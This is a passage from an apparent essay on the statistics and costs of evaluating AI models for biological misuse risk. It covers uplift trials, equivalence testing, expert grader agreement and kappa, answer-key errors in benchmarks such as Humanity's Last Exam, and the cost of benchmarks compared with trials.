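The result is consistent with the forecast on a relative scale but not on an absolute one. The forecasters expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the interval. They also expected a gain of 15 percentage points, but the data rule out a gain of more than about seven. Active Site concluded that the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That conclusion is fair if "large" means 15 points or a fivefold increase, but AI could still double a small risk.

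Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to run an equivalence test before claiming that a model makes no difference. The developer decides before the trial how large an effect it could tolerate, then tests whether the data rule out a larger one. A result like Active Site's would pass if the limit were five times the control rate, but fail if it were twice the control rate.

Ruling out an effect takes about as many people as finding one. If 6.6% of people finished with or without AI, a trial would need roughly 360 people per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate. A developer with a budget for 20 biologists can't run a trial large enough to do this.

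### Description or hypothesis tests?

The Los Alamos pilot is the most extreme case, with five people in each group. At that size, the usual exact test gives a significant result at the 5% level only if one group has at least four more successes than the other. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that uplift studies should not pursue statistical power at all, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a formal test to be conclusive.

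The proposed alternative is to record in detail what people do. Several observers would independently note the number and type of mistakes at each stage and how people used the AI. These observations would count as much as the success rates. Researchers can also use them to identify safeguards that they could not identify from a success rate. For instance, after seeing an AI describe buttons that did not exist on laboratory equipment, the Los Alamos team suggested that models might refuse to give novices specific instructions for common biology equipment.

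The team still prefers larger studies. Its rule of thumb is that the number of participants given AI should be about one divided by the probability that an attacker gives up after a failed attempt. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up, the study would need 100 people in that group, so that it could detect uplift that happens about 1% of the time. But 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such case, and a 95% chance would take about 300. It is also unclear why an attacker's persistence should be related to how often AI help works.

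The larger difficulty is that just describing what people did with AI can't show what they would have done without it. The Los Alamos team replies that nobody currently needs an unambiguous go/no-go answer from these studies, but developers sometimes do. For example, when Anthropic was choosing safeguards for Claude Opus 4, it needed to know whether the model gave people more help than the internet alone.

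Vaccaro and colleagues instead want large, pre-registered trials, in which researchers record their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Pre-registration stops researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most convenient answer. Because a public plan could reveal dangerous methods, they suggest that government AI institutes keep the plans in restricted registries.

The registered plan for Active Site's trial specified a statistical test that is unreliable when successes are rare. Hong and colleagues switched to a more suitable one, and registered the change before anyone analysing the data knew which group was which. Readers can therefore be fairly confident that the researchers didn't pick the test to suit the result.

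Supporters of formal trials disagree about which mistake is worse. Vaccaro and colleagues worry most about missing a real danger, so they ask for 95% power and lenient corrections when a study tests many outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives more weight to avoiding false alarms, which could set bad precedents in a young field, and recommends a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of 5% for new claims. With 317 people per arm, the power to detect a doubling would drop from 80% to about 50% under the stricter threshold. For misuse testing, Vaccaro and colleagues' view seems more sensible, since unnecessary safeguards are usually easier to undo than a weapons attack.

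The same participants can also be used for both description and formal testing. SecureBio and RAND reviewed the transcripts from Active Site's trial to find out why AI had helped so little. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. This affects how to interpret the null result today, because better models can correct bad advice. Researchers needed the transcripts to discover this problem, as well as the randomised comparison to learn how the control arm would do.

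### Getting more from the same people

A small study can detect smaller differences if each person works both with and without AI, as the ten novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues did, because this removes much of the variation between people from the comparison. Suppose 16 specialists each do one task with AI and a similar one without it. If the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.5, the smallest detectable difference is about 0.7 standard deviations, half what it would be if the same 16 people were split into two groups of eight.

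This works well for question sets, but less well for skills that people keep. Someone who has learned to grow cells with a model's help can't become a novice again for the second half of the trial. Even with question sets, people may pick up facts or habits from the AI and use them when working without it, which would make the uplift look smaller than it is.

Another option is to score partial progress. Hong and colleagues registered a milestone for each task, but most came so late in the procedure that they hardly separated people who had made real progress from people who had made none. Breaking the tasks into smaller steps was more informative. The estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. But the steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth has already passed the first four. People can also get further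 and still fail to make a virus.

The Los Alamos team would go further and let people start each stage even if they had failed the one before. In its pilot, five of the nine people who reached the second day on their first attempt failed there, so only four tried the third. If the team had supplied fresh materials, all ten participants could have tried it. This would make the test less realistic, because an attacker who fails at one stage doesn't get a working sample for the next.

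Researchers can also pool results from several tasks in one statistical model. When Hong and colleagues did this, their estimate of the ratio for the core tasks rose from 0.79 to 1.32, with a 78% probability that AI helped. The estimate changed direction because the model used results from all five tasks, and the AI group had done better on four of them. Pooling is reasonable if AI helps with all laboratory work in much the same way, but less convincing if AI helps people grow cells and misleads them about DNA, as the transcripts suggest. The team also added this analysis after the trial, although three alternative models gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

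Repeating the trial would provide new evidence, but reaching 317 people per arm would take about four trials of Active Site's size, or two years at two trials a year. The AI models would change during that time, so the combined result would be an average over several generations of models, none of them current.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* proposes large studies, possibly run by a consortium, to find out exactly where AI helps people. Researchers could then turn those findings into automated tests for later models. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest using benchmark scores to predict how much a new model would help people, with human trials as spot checks. But researchers would have to fit that prediction to past trials, each of which supplies only one or a few uplift estimates. There aren't yet enough trials to do this reliably, especially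 since their tasks differ so much.

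## What does it cost when experts disagree?

When a developer relies on a handful of specialists and they disagree, it can either pay for more of their time to settle the matter or accept a less reliable result.

Specialists may disagree about which answer to a technical question is correct, such as whether a longer copying step would fix a failed PCR experiment. They may agree that an answer is correct but disagree about how dangerous it would be in a beginner's hands. They may also agree on how every answer in a test was marked but draw different conclusions about the risk of releasing the model. Experiments can often settle technical disputes, but they cannot show how likely a model is to help a future attacker.

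### Disputes over the correct answer

Specialists often reach answers that differ from a test's official key. On GPQA, a widely used set of graduate-level science questions, expert validators chose the official answer only about two-thirds of the time. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two figures for this, 66.5% and 64.8%, each with a margin of four percentage points.

Validators make mistakes too, so this doesn't mean that a third of the answer key is wrong. The same uncertainty affects the Virology Capabilities Test, on which experts averaged about 22%. Very hard questions and wrong official answers both lower the experts' score, so the score alone can't show how much each contributes. To find out, someone has to show specialists the official answers with their justifications and ask whether they accept them.

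Several groups have done this for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions organised by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Its rules ban questions about weapons of mass destruction, but its biology and chemistry questions require much the same expertise as a dangerous-capability test.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) required contributors to submit questions that leading models got wrong, and about 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts met this condition. Reviewers with graduate degrees then spent roughly three to five minutes on each review, and they didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

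Keeping only the questions that models fail also tends to keep questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, nearly all of those 3,500 would have passed the check and made up about 27% of the questions that reached human reviewers.

FutureHouse audited the 321 text-only biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using its own literature-search software and outside specialists. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the audit found about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted roughly 30% of the answers and supported roughly 50%, and that the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

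Phan and colleagues then reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disputed about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to mark a question as disputed. For the whole public set, they estimate 15.4%, based on a sample of 300 questions.

Suppose three reviewers each have a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound answer, independently of each other. At least one will reject it 27% of the time, but a majority will do so only about 3% of the time. Adding reviewers therefore makes a test look worse if a single dissent is enough to reject an answer, and better if rejection requires a majority, even if the questions stay the same.

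It's hard to say which audit is closer to the truth. FutureHouse compared answers with published papers, but some contributors based their questions on their own laboratory experience, which the literature may not cover. In several cases, Phan and colleagues could confirm an answer only because one reviewer happened to know a crucial fact or a decades-old paper. But Phan's team has a reason to defend its own test. Even if only 18% of the official answers were wrong, a model that got every question right would score 82%.

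*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough audit by the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Outside specialists judged each question, answer and explanation, AI models attempted the question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. When a question was flawed but fixable, two outside teams separately proposed corrections, and the in-house experts chose between them or combined them. This produced another 1,143 usable questions. The remaining 689, or 28%, are still unresolved, in some cases because the experts could not agree.

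Eight leading models scored an average of seven to ten percentage points higher on the corrected test. On questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. Part of this gain could be an artefact, because AI models helped find and fix the errors, which may have favoured the answers that models tend to give. But an error of even a few points could hide a real difference between two models, or make a model appear to pass a threshold it hadn't reached.

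If two specialists each spent an hour checking every question, 2,500 questions would take 5,000 hours and cost $350,000 at $70 an hour. By comparison, the prize fund for people who submitted questions was $500,000.

### Disputes over danger

There is no answer key for how dangerous an answer is, so the usual check is whether specialists working separately give it the same rating. But the percentage of ratings that match can be misleading. Suppose two biologists each flag 20 out of 100 answers as dangerous, and only ten of those are the same. They agree on 80 answers, but 70 of those are ones that neither flagged. Of the 30 answers that at least one of them flagged, they agree on only ten.

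Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If both biologists flagged 20% of answers at random, they would both flag 4% and both pass 64%, so pₑ is 0.68. This gives:

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so ratings with a kappa of about 0.38 are a poor basis for a decision about a dangerous model.

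Kappa can also make graders look worse than they are. In a medical study, *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people gave identical scores 97% of the time on one measure, but kappa was −0.01. More than 90% of the conversations received the same score, so chance would have produced about as much agreement. The same could happen in a safety test where a model almost never gives a dangerous answer, so developers should report the raw percentage of agreement alongside kappa.

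Few published figures seem to exist on how well experts agree about biological, chemical or cyber danger, but Jin and colleagues provide some for chemistry and biology. Three experts, working separately and without knowing which model they were grading, scored 50 conversations for how well the model resisted attempts to get harmful help, and 50 answers for how usable any harmful content was. When they sorted the material into three verdicts, their agreement (kappa) was 0.71 for the conversations and 0.68 for the answers.

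The experts' numerical scores agreed even more closely. Jin and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the answers rather than the graders. It was 0.91 for the conversations and 0.85 for the answers. These results are encouraging, but they come from only three people and 50 items of each type.

One of the three experts consistently gave lower scores. On a scale of 0 to 100, this expert gave the harmful answers an average of 36.3, while the others gave 43.7 and 46.1, and scored the models' defences about 11 points lower than the others did. This seems more like a marking habit, such as a reluctance to use the top of the scale, than simply greater worry about AI, because a lower score means less usable harmful content in one exercise but weaker defences in the other. The habit has little effect on which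 answers rank as most harmful, but if a developer had set its limit at an average of 40 points, the choice of expert would have determined whether the average exceeded it.

For computer security, *Code Red! On the Harmfulness of Applying Off-the-shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports much higher agreement. Three of its authors rated 1,000 replies to programming requests on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and kappa was between 0.91 and 0.95 for each pair. But they mostly had to recognise whether a model had refused, given a warning or simply answered. Security specialists seem more likely to disagree about how much damage an attacker could do with a reply, which the raters did not have to judge. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Shoufan and Damiani that found security experts' assessments were especially unreliable when only a few experts took part.

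### What more graders cost

A developer can reduce the effect of individual graders by averaging several of them. The Spearman-Brown formula estimates how many it needs:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one grader's scores, k is the number of graders, and R is the reliability of their average. Reliability runs from 0, where scores are pure noise, to 1, where they reflect only real differences between answers. If r is 0.5, two graders reach 0.67, three reach 0.75 and four reach 0.8:

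R = 4 × 0.5 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8

Suppose 200 answers need grading and each takes 15 minutes. One grader would need 50 hours, which costs $3,500 at $70 an hour.

| Reliability of one grader | Graders needed for 0.8 | Cost | Graders needed for 0.9 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | $35,000 | 21 | $73,500 |
| 0.5 | 4 | $14,000 | 9 | $31,500 |
| 0.7 | 2 | $7,000 | 4 | $14,000 |
| 0.85 | 1 | $3,500 | 2 | $7,000 |

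The two biologists who agreed on 80% of the answers would be near the top of this table. They flag equal shares of the answers, so their kappa of 0.375 is also the correlation between their verdicts and can be used as r. The developer would need seven such graders to reach 0.8, but one would be enough if the experts agreed as well as those in the study by Jin and colleagues. It is therefore worth measuring agreement on a small sample before hiring anyone for the full job.

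Finding enough experts may be harder than finding the money to pay them. With four graders per plan, each of the 12 biologists in Amazon's trial would have had to do about 61 reviews instead of about 31. Any new graders would also need vetting.

The formula assumes that graders make independent mistakes. If all four learned the same wrong fact in graduate school, their average will be wrong however well they agree. A high reliability score therefore can't replace a check against an experiment or the literature. Shared mistakes are also a reason to choose graders with different backgrounds, though this may lower their agreement at first.

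Many developers will want a single verdict on each answer, so they need adjudication, in which the graders discuss a dispute or another grader decides it. Suppose two graders mark the same 200 answers and disagree on 40. A third specialist spends 15 minutes reading each disputed answer, then all three discuss it for another 15 minutes. This takes an hour of paid time per dispute, or 40 hours in total. At $70 an hour, adjudication adds $2,800 to the $7,000 cost of the original grading. If the third specialist instead charges Handshake's top rate of $158 an hour, it adds $4,560.

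Dropping disputed questions is cheaper, but it can change what the test measures. Experts probably disagree most about difficult and unusual problems, which often separate specialists from well-read beginners. If Alibaba's team had discarded every question it couldn't resolve, it would have lost more than a quarter of the test.

### Should developers remove disagreement or report it?

Graders sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake. If one overlooks that a PCR step is too short, recording that opinion next to the correct one is not useful. McCaslin and colleagues also list unclear instructions, borderline answers and personal bias as causes of disagreement. Better instructions can help with these. While developing their reporting standard, STREAM, they asked five people to score two recent model reports using a draft of the standard, then clarified its wording in response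 to their comments. Training could also teach a strict grader to use the whole scale.

But a lone dissenter may know something the others don't, like the reviewer who remembered the decades-old paper. This matters especially in weapons testing, where perhaps only one of three biologists has worked with the organism. If that biologist says a protocol would work and the other two doubt it, a majority vote would discard the best-informed opinion. McCaslin and colleagues warn that voting can suppress legitimate dissent, but also that letting one person decide gives that person too much influence.

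An average can hide this kind of dissent. The biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4. Five experts would produce that median if they all gave a 2, but also if they gave 0, 1, 2, 4 and 4. In the second case, two of the five would have thought the model's help was as good as a world-leading specialist's, and a developer would presumably want to hear their reasons before releasing the model.

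Reporting every objection has drawbacks too. A reader who sees only that one expert objected can't tell whether that expert noticed something the others missed or was careless, and the full explanation may be too dangerous to publish. If any objection could hold up a release, one very cautious grader would have a veto. The best approach is probably to resolve the disputes that evidence can settle and report the rest with reasons. Zhai and colleagues do something like this with their 689 unresolved questions, publishing each with labels for the source of the uncertainty and the kind of expert who could resolve it. A developer could also use such a list to decide whom to recruit next.

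STREAM allows both approaches. When people grade a test, it asks for the number of graders, their qualifications and any institutional affiliation, and how the developer recruited them. The developer should also report whether graders knew whose answers they were marking, how many marked each answer, and how disputes were settled. The minimum standard on agreement requires only a statement of whether agreement was high. Full credit requires a statistic such as kappa, or a description of the disagreements if no statistic is suitable. The developer should also point out any dispute that could change the conclusion about what the model can do.

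It is unclear how many developers follow these rules, but McCaslin and colleagues say model reports often leave out basic details of method. If at least two people had already graded the same answers, reporting how much the graders agreed would add almost nothing to the cost of a test. If only one person graded each answer, the developer would have to pay a second person to grade at least a sample.

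### Disputes over what a result means

Experts can agree on every mark and still disagree about how much risk a model poses. Active Site's trial ruled out a fivefold increase in the success rate but not a doubling. One specialist might find this reassuring, while another might think that doubling the number of people who could make a virus would be unacceptable. Both would have read the result correctly, and a more precise estimate would help only if it fell clearly above or clearly below both specialists' limits for an acceptable increase.

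Outside reviewers complained that Anthropic relied on too few experts to judge Mythos 5.1. Hiring more could address that complaint, but it would do much less to settle a dispute about how much risk is tolerable, because the new experts would have their own views on that too.

In cyber security, researchers can at least compare expert judgement with what has happened. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares experts' ranking of security risks with incident data. Prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the material a model reads, came first in the experts' ranking but twelfth in the incident data. Deliberate misuse of language models as weapons came seventeenth in the experts' ranking but eighth in the incident data.

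Overall agreement between the two rankings, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises near misses less than large differences, was 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), so it may be no better than chance. The experts aren't necessarily wrong, since they may have given more weight to severe attacks that are still rare. There doesn't seem to be a comparable collection of AI-related incidents for biological and chemical weapons, so specialists in those fields have even less to test their judgement against.

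These disputes can cost far more than disputes over grading. A developer might delay a release, add safeguards it doesn't need, or pay for another trial. Repeating Active Site's trial would cost $1.9 million at the original price, over a hundred times as much as having four specialists grade the 200 answers above.

A cheaper precaution is to agree on what a result would mean before anyone sees it. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores before the test. In their invented example, undergraduates average 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and a model's score below that is strong evidence that it lacks expert-level skill. A higher score means only that more testing is needed, partly because about 30% of the questions cover techniques an attacker probably wouldn't use.

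They also ask developers to say what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and to describe any notable disagreement about how to interpret the results. A four-hour meeting for ten specialists to discuss the thresholds would cost $2,800 if each were paid $70 an hour. Some may still change their minds after seeing the result, but with a written record they would have to explain why.

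## How do these costs compare with those of capability tests?

Capability tests used to be cheap because almost anyone could help to build them. The best-known example is ImageNet, a collection of about 14.2 million photographs sorted into 21,841 categories. About 49,000 people from 167 countries labelled the photographs over several years, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). They were crowd workers, people without specialist training who do short online tasks for pay. They found the work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can post such tasks.

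*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team chose pictures for each category. The team collected candidates from search engines, and workers who had seen a definition of the category picked out the ones that matched. Several people voted on each picture independently, and the team kept only pictures with a convincing majority. To find out how many votes a category needed, the team first had at least ten people vote on a sample of its pictures. Five votes might be needed to decide whether a picture showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer would be enough for a cat of any breed.

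Lecture slides from Georgia Tech reproduce a 2008 example in which a worker earns one cent for answering "Is this a dog?" At that price, three votes on every picture in ImageNet would have cost about $426,000, not counting votes on pictures the team rejected.

Crowd workers could write test questions too. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, paid them to write up to five questions about a paragraph from Wikipedia and highlight each answer in the text. The workers had about four minutes for each of 23,215 paragraphs and earned $9 an hour, so the 107,785 questions cost roughly:

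23,215 × (4/60) × $9 ≈ $13,900

$13,900 / 107,785 ≈ 13 cents a question

That leaves out the platform's fees and the extra answers that Rajpurkar and colleagues bought, at about six cents each, for the questions they used in testing.

Nine dollars an hour was good pay for this kind of work. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) covered 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks and found a median wage of about $2 an hour. Only 4% earned more than $7.25, the US federal minimum wage.

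### When does a majority vote work?

Suppose each worker answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of five is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

Four extra votes, at a cent each, cut the error rate from 10% to under 1%. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which introduced a harder version of SQuAD, used the same method to check its questions. It collected an average of 4.8 answers per question and took the majority answer. At a minute per answer and $10.50 an hour, that comes to about 84 cents a question.

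Paying for more votes makes a label less accurate when most workers get the question wrong. If a photograph shows a pet ferret and only 40% of workers can tell that it isn't a black-footed ferret, an endangered wild species, a majority of five will be right 32% of the time and a majority of 25 only 15% of the time. If workers are guessing between two options, no number of votes improves on a coin toss. A crowd of lay graders would be guessing in this way between the two fluent explanations of a failed PCR experiment.

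For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) asked 20 experts with graduate-level training to check 13,450 of ImageNet's wildlife pictures, and 12.3% had the wrong label. The error rate was 7% for birds and 27% for reptiles. Nearly all of the 50 pictures in the black-footed ferret category were mislabelled, and most of those showed pet ferrets indoors. In the centipede category, 60% were mislabelled, and most of those showed millipedes or caterpillars. Luccioni and Rolnick think the labellers' inexperience was probably the main cause.

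ImageNet's own quality checks had missed this, and the checkers probably couldn't tell the two ferrets apart either. Russakovsky and colleagues reported that 99.7% of labels were correct, based partly on a separate group's checks of samples of the mammals and vehicles. The team also looked at 1,500 test pictures and found five errors. But wild animals make up about 27% of the pictures that Luccioni and Rolnick drew on, so mistakes among them alone would make about 3.3% of all labels wrong, roughly ten times the reported error rate.

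A second group of crowd workers has the same trouble when correcting the first group's labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) paid crowd workers $7.20 an hour, or about one cent a picture, to review labels that a program had flagged as suspicious. One picture of a camel spider was labeled "tick". The program suggested "scorpion", which was also wrong, and the workers got it wrong too.

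### What crowd workers cost now

Crowd work costs more than it did in 2017. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* recommends paying participants at least $12 an hour and sets a minimum of $8. Companies also pay a fee of about 43%, so an hour at the recommended rate costs them $17.14. At that price, a five-second label would cost about 2.4 cents, or 12 cents with five votes.

Prolific also cites research by Aksoy and Nevo (2025), which suggests paying at least $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and about $16 for half-hour ones. Lower offers attract a narrower range of people, which could bias a study.

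People who do this sort of work for AI companies' contractors earn similar amounts. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey by a union and an advocacy group, reports a median of $15 an hour among 160 data workers in the United States. About two-thirds of them spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. The survey went out through social media and workers' networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Still, 87% said they regularly got tasks for which they had too little training, which can leave many workers with the same gaps in knowledge.

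Voting also removes much of the saving on wages. An hour's work from each of five Prolific workers costs a company about $86 in total. Mercor offers biologists with doctorates $65 to $70 an hour, and the company also pays the platform a fee. If a biologist can label answers as fast as each crowd worker, the biologist costs about the same as the five workers and is more likely to be right. The crowd's main advantage is its size, since no company could hire 49,000 virologists to label 14 million items.

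### Capability tests need specialists too

Researchers learn little about a strong model from questions that any careful person could write and answer. In 2016, the best model that Rajpurkar and colleagues built for SQuAD scored 51%, against 86.8% for people, so the test could still measure large improvements. By early 2025, leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular test that covers dozens of academic subjects, and test builders had to look for harder questions.

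The rise in payments for questions that models get wrong shows how much harder such questions became to write. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (2022) paid crowd workers $2 to write a question and a $1 bonus if a model got it wrong. Five other workers then answered each question for 40 cents each, which brought the cost per question to $4 before bonuses and fees. Humanity's Last Exam (Phan et al.), which accepted only questions that beat leading models, offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 and $500 for each of the next 500.

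These prizes drew questions from nearly 1,000 contributors at more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. Spread over the final 2,500 questions, the $500,000 prize fund comes to $200 each, which is cheap for graduate-level work. But there were only 550 prizes, so at least 78% of the questions won no money. Anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author of the paper, which was probably worth more than $500 to many academics. If each of the roughly 13,000 questions that reached human reviewers took an hour to write, the writing alone would have cost $910,000 at $70 an hour.

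Builders who hire specialists directly can't rely on this unpaid work. In an essay for METR, Luca Righetti estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million. LAB-Bench is a set of questions about practical biology research, such as reading figures, searching databases and finding mistakes in protocols. Righetti doesn't break down either figure.

The virology test has 279 questions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives:

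$400,000 / 279 ≈ $1,430 a question

LAB-Bench has roughly 2,400 questions, so each cost about $1,200.

Cost per question is a rough measure, because it depends on what counts as a question. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to LAB-Bench with 1,912 tasks, but 603 of these are 201 questions about figures and tables, each asked in three ways. Another 400 come from 20 templates that a biologist wrote and the team filled with different DNA sequences or other data. LAB-Bench also had many formulaic sequence questions, so the questions that specialists wrote individually probably cost more than $1,200 each.

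The virology test's cost per question can also be higher for some developers. Of its 279 questions, 172 require images, and Beam's developers tested their model on only the other 107. If only those 107 are usable, the test cost about $3,740 per question.

### Comparing like with like

The table compares the cost of these tests with that of two kinds of uplift trial. A cost per question can't be compared directly with a cost per participant, so the table also gives the cost of getting a first result and of getting a result for the next model.

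| Test | Who does most of the work | Cost per unit | First result | Next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture labels, 2021 rate | Crowd workers | 1 cent a label, 5 cents with five votes | Depends on size | Computing only |
| SQuAD | Crowd workers | 13 cents a question | About $13,900 | Computing only |
| Reading questions, 2022 | Crowd workers | $4 a question | Depends on size | Computing only |
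| Humanity's Last Exam | Specialists, mostly without pay | $200 a question in prizes | $500,000 in prizes | Computing only |
| LAB-Bench | Specialists | About $1,200 a question | $2.9 million | Computing only |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Specialists | About $1,430 a question | $0.4 million (estimate) | Computing only |
| Remote planning trial with 150 people | Novices, with specialist graders | $780 a participant | $117,000 in pay | $117,000 in pay |
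| Active Site's laboratory trial | Novices | $12,400 a participant | $1.9 million | At least $660,000 in pay |

The remote trial is hypothetical. Its estimated cost combines Mercor's $640 a person with two hours of specialist grading for each plan, and excludes study design.

Safety tests do not always cost more than capability tests. LAB-Bench, built to measure research ability, cost $1 million more than Active Site's trial, one of the most elaborate published safety tests. Costs differ even more within safety testing, where the trial cost nearly five times as much as the virology test.

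The comparison has limits. Righetti helped lead the trial, so he has a reason to compare it with expensive benchmarks. Developers have also used parts of LAB-Bench to look for biological risk, including ProtocolQA, which OpenAI adapted into an open-question version. A company that borrows such a test gets a safety result without paying to build one.

The costs are also hard to compare because the tests inform different decisions. Active Site's trial made clear that a high score on the virology test doesn't show that beginners could do the laboratory work. The virology test is cheap, but a developer couldn't use it to find out what beginners can do.

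### What does a second result cost?

The costs of a question set and a trial differ most when another model has to be tested. Running a model ten times on each of 279 questions, at an assumed 50 cents an attempt, would cost about $1,400. Having a specialist grade 279 open answers, at 15 minutes each, would add about $4,900 per model. Laurent and colleagues avoid some of this grading by using programs to check the model's designs, for instance by simulating a PCR experiment with the pieces of DNA it has chosen.

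Repeating a trial requires recruiting people again. At Active Site's 2026 rates, another 153 participants would earn between about $660,000 and $990,000, not counting supplies and staff. A developer could save about half of that by reusing the old control arm, since those people never used a model during the trial. But the two groups would then no longer be randomly assigned from the same pool, so a better result might only mean that more capable students had applied that year.

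If ten models took the virology test, building it would cost about $40,000 per model, and running and perhaps grading it would add a few thousand dollars for each. Ten trials on Active Site's scale, one for each model, would average nearly $800,000 each, even if the last nine cost only the participants' pay.

Righetti replies, in a footnote to the METR essay, that most benchmarks don't last long enough to have this advantage. A test that is useful mainly for confirming that models can't beat experts loses most of its value once a model does, which he says usually happens within months. He therefore thinks the yearly costs of benchmarks and trials are closer than they look.

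This can be checked by dividing the cost of building a test by its useful life:

yearly cost = building cost / useful life in years

Two trials a year cost $3.8 million. A test that cost $2.9 million, like LAB-Bench, would be about as expensive if its owners had to replace it every nine months. A $0.4 million test would have to be replaced every five or six weeks. Righetti's argument therefore works fairly well for a test as expensive as LAB-Bench, but poorly for one as cheap as the virology test, unless it really becomes useless in weeks.

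LAB-Bench lasted longer than nine months. It appeared in 2024 and its successor in 2026, so its building cost, spread over that period, was roughly $1.5 million a year. Laurent and colleagues say that models came close to the maximum or surpassed people on several parts of it, but still found the database questions difficult. Replacing a test can cost less than building the first one. For example, the team created some of the new literature questions by rewording old ones so that models have to answer without a list of options. The new test should last a while, since the models they tested scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on it than on the old one.

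How long a test stays useful also depends on what a developer wants from it. The virology test could hardly ever show that models were worse than experts, because a leading model already outperformed most virologists by early 2025. Developers still run it, and it can still show whether the next model is better, because Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 leaves plenty of room for improvement. A company that needs only this comparison gets several years of use from a $0.4 million test, but one that needs proof of safety has to pay for something else.

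### Specialist content and safety purpose

A virology test differs from ImageNet both in needing specialists and in being about safety. To separate the effects of these two differences on cost, we can compare tests that differ in only one of them.

A LAB-Bench question has specialist content but no safety purpose, and it costs about $1,200, or 300 times as much as a $4 crowd-written reading question. Higher wages explain only a small part of the difference, since a biologist at $70 an hour earns less than five times as much as a crowd worker at $15. The rest comes from the time spent on each question. At those wages, $4 pays for 16 minutes of a crowd worker's time, and $1,200 pays for about 17 hours of a biologist's. Some of LAB-Bench's budget presumably went on staff and software, so the specialists may have spent less than 17 hours on each question.

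Much of the time goes into the work that Laurent and colleagues describe. For the literature questions in LABBench2, people with doctorates, or studying for them, had to write questions that only one source could answer and make sure no other source contradicted the answer. Other contractors and staff then reviewed and revised each question over several rounds. For the protocol questions, specialists had to find a mistake that would certainly ruin the experiment.

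LAB-Bench and the virology test both have specialist content, but only the virology test has a safety purpose. It cost about $1,430 per question, compared with about $1,200 for LAB-Bench. This 20% difference is too small to mean much. The virology test's $0.4 million total is an estimate, and if the true figure were $350,000, each question would have cost about $1,250. LAB-Bench also includes formulaic questions, which lower its average. The job listings also show no clear premium for safety work.

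Safety testing that doesn't need specialist knowledge doesn't seem expensive either. Some workers in the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey do red teaming, trying to provoke a model into biased or toxic replies. The survey doesn't list their pay separately, but the median for all respondents was $15 an hour.

A third factor is the use of people as subjects, which adds costs that can be mistaken for the cost of safety testing. Active Site's participants did ordinary laboratory work with harmless materials. A company testing whether AI makes students better at biology could run nearly the same trial, with the same wages, equipment and eight-week duration.

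Safety adds costs that these prices leave out. The virology test excludes explicitly hazardous material, so its builders could avoid some of the vetting and secrecy that a more realistic weapons test would require. Builders of a weapons test also couldn't keep costs down by inviting questions from anyone, as Humanity's Last Exam did. Asking a thousand strangers in 50 countries for their best questions about making a weapon would create the information hazard that the test is supposed to help prevent. The builders would have to hire a few people they trusted and pay them for all of their time.

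## Can the work be done with less specialist time?

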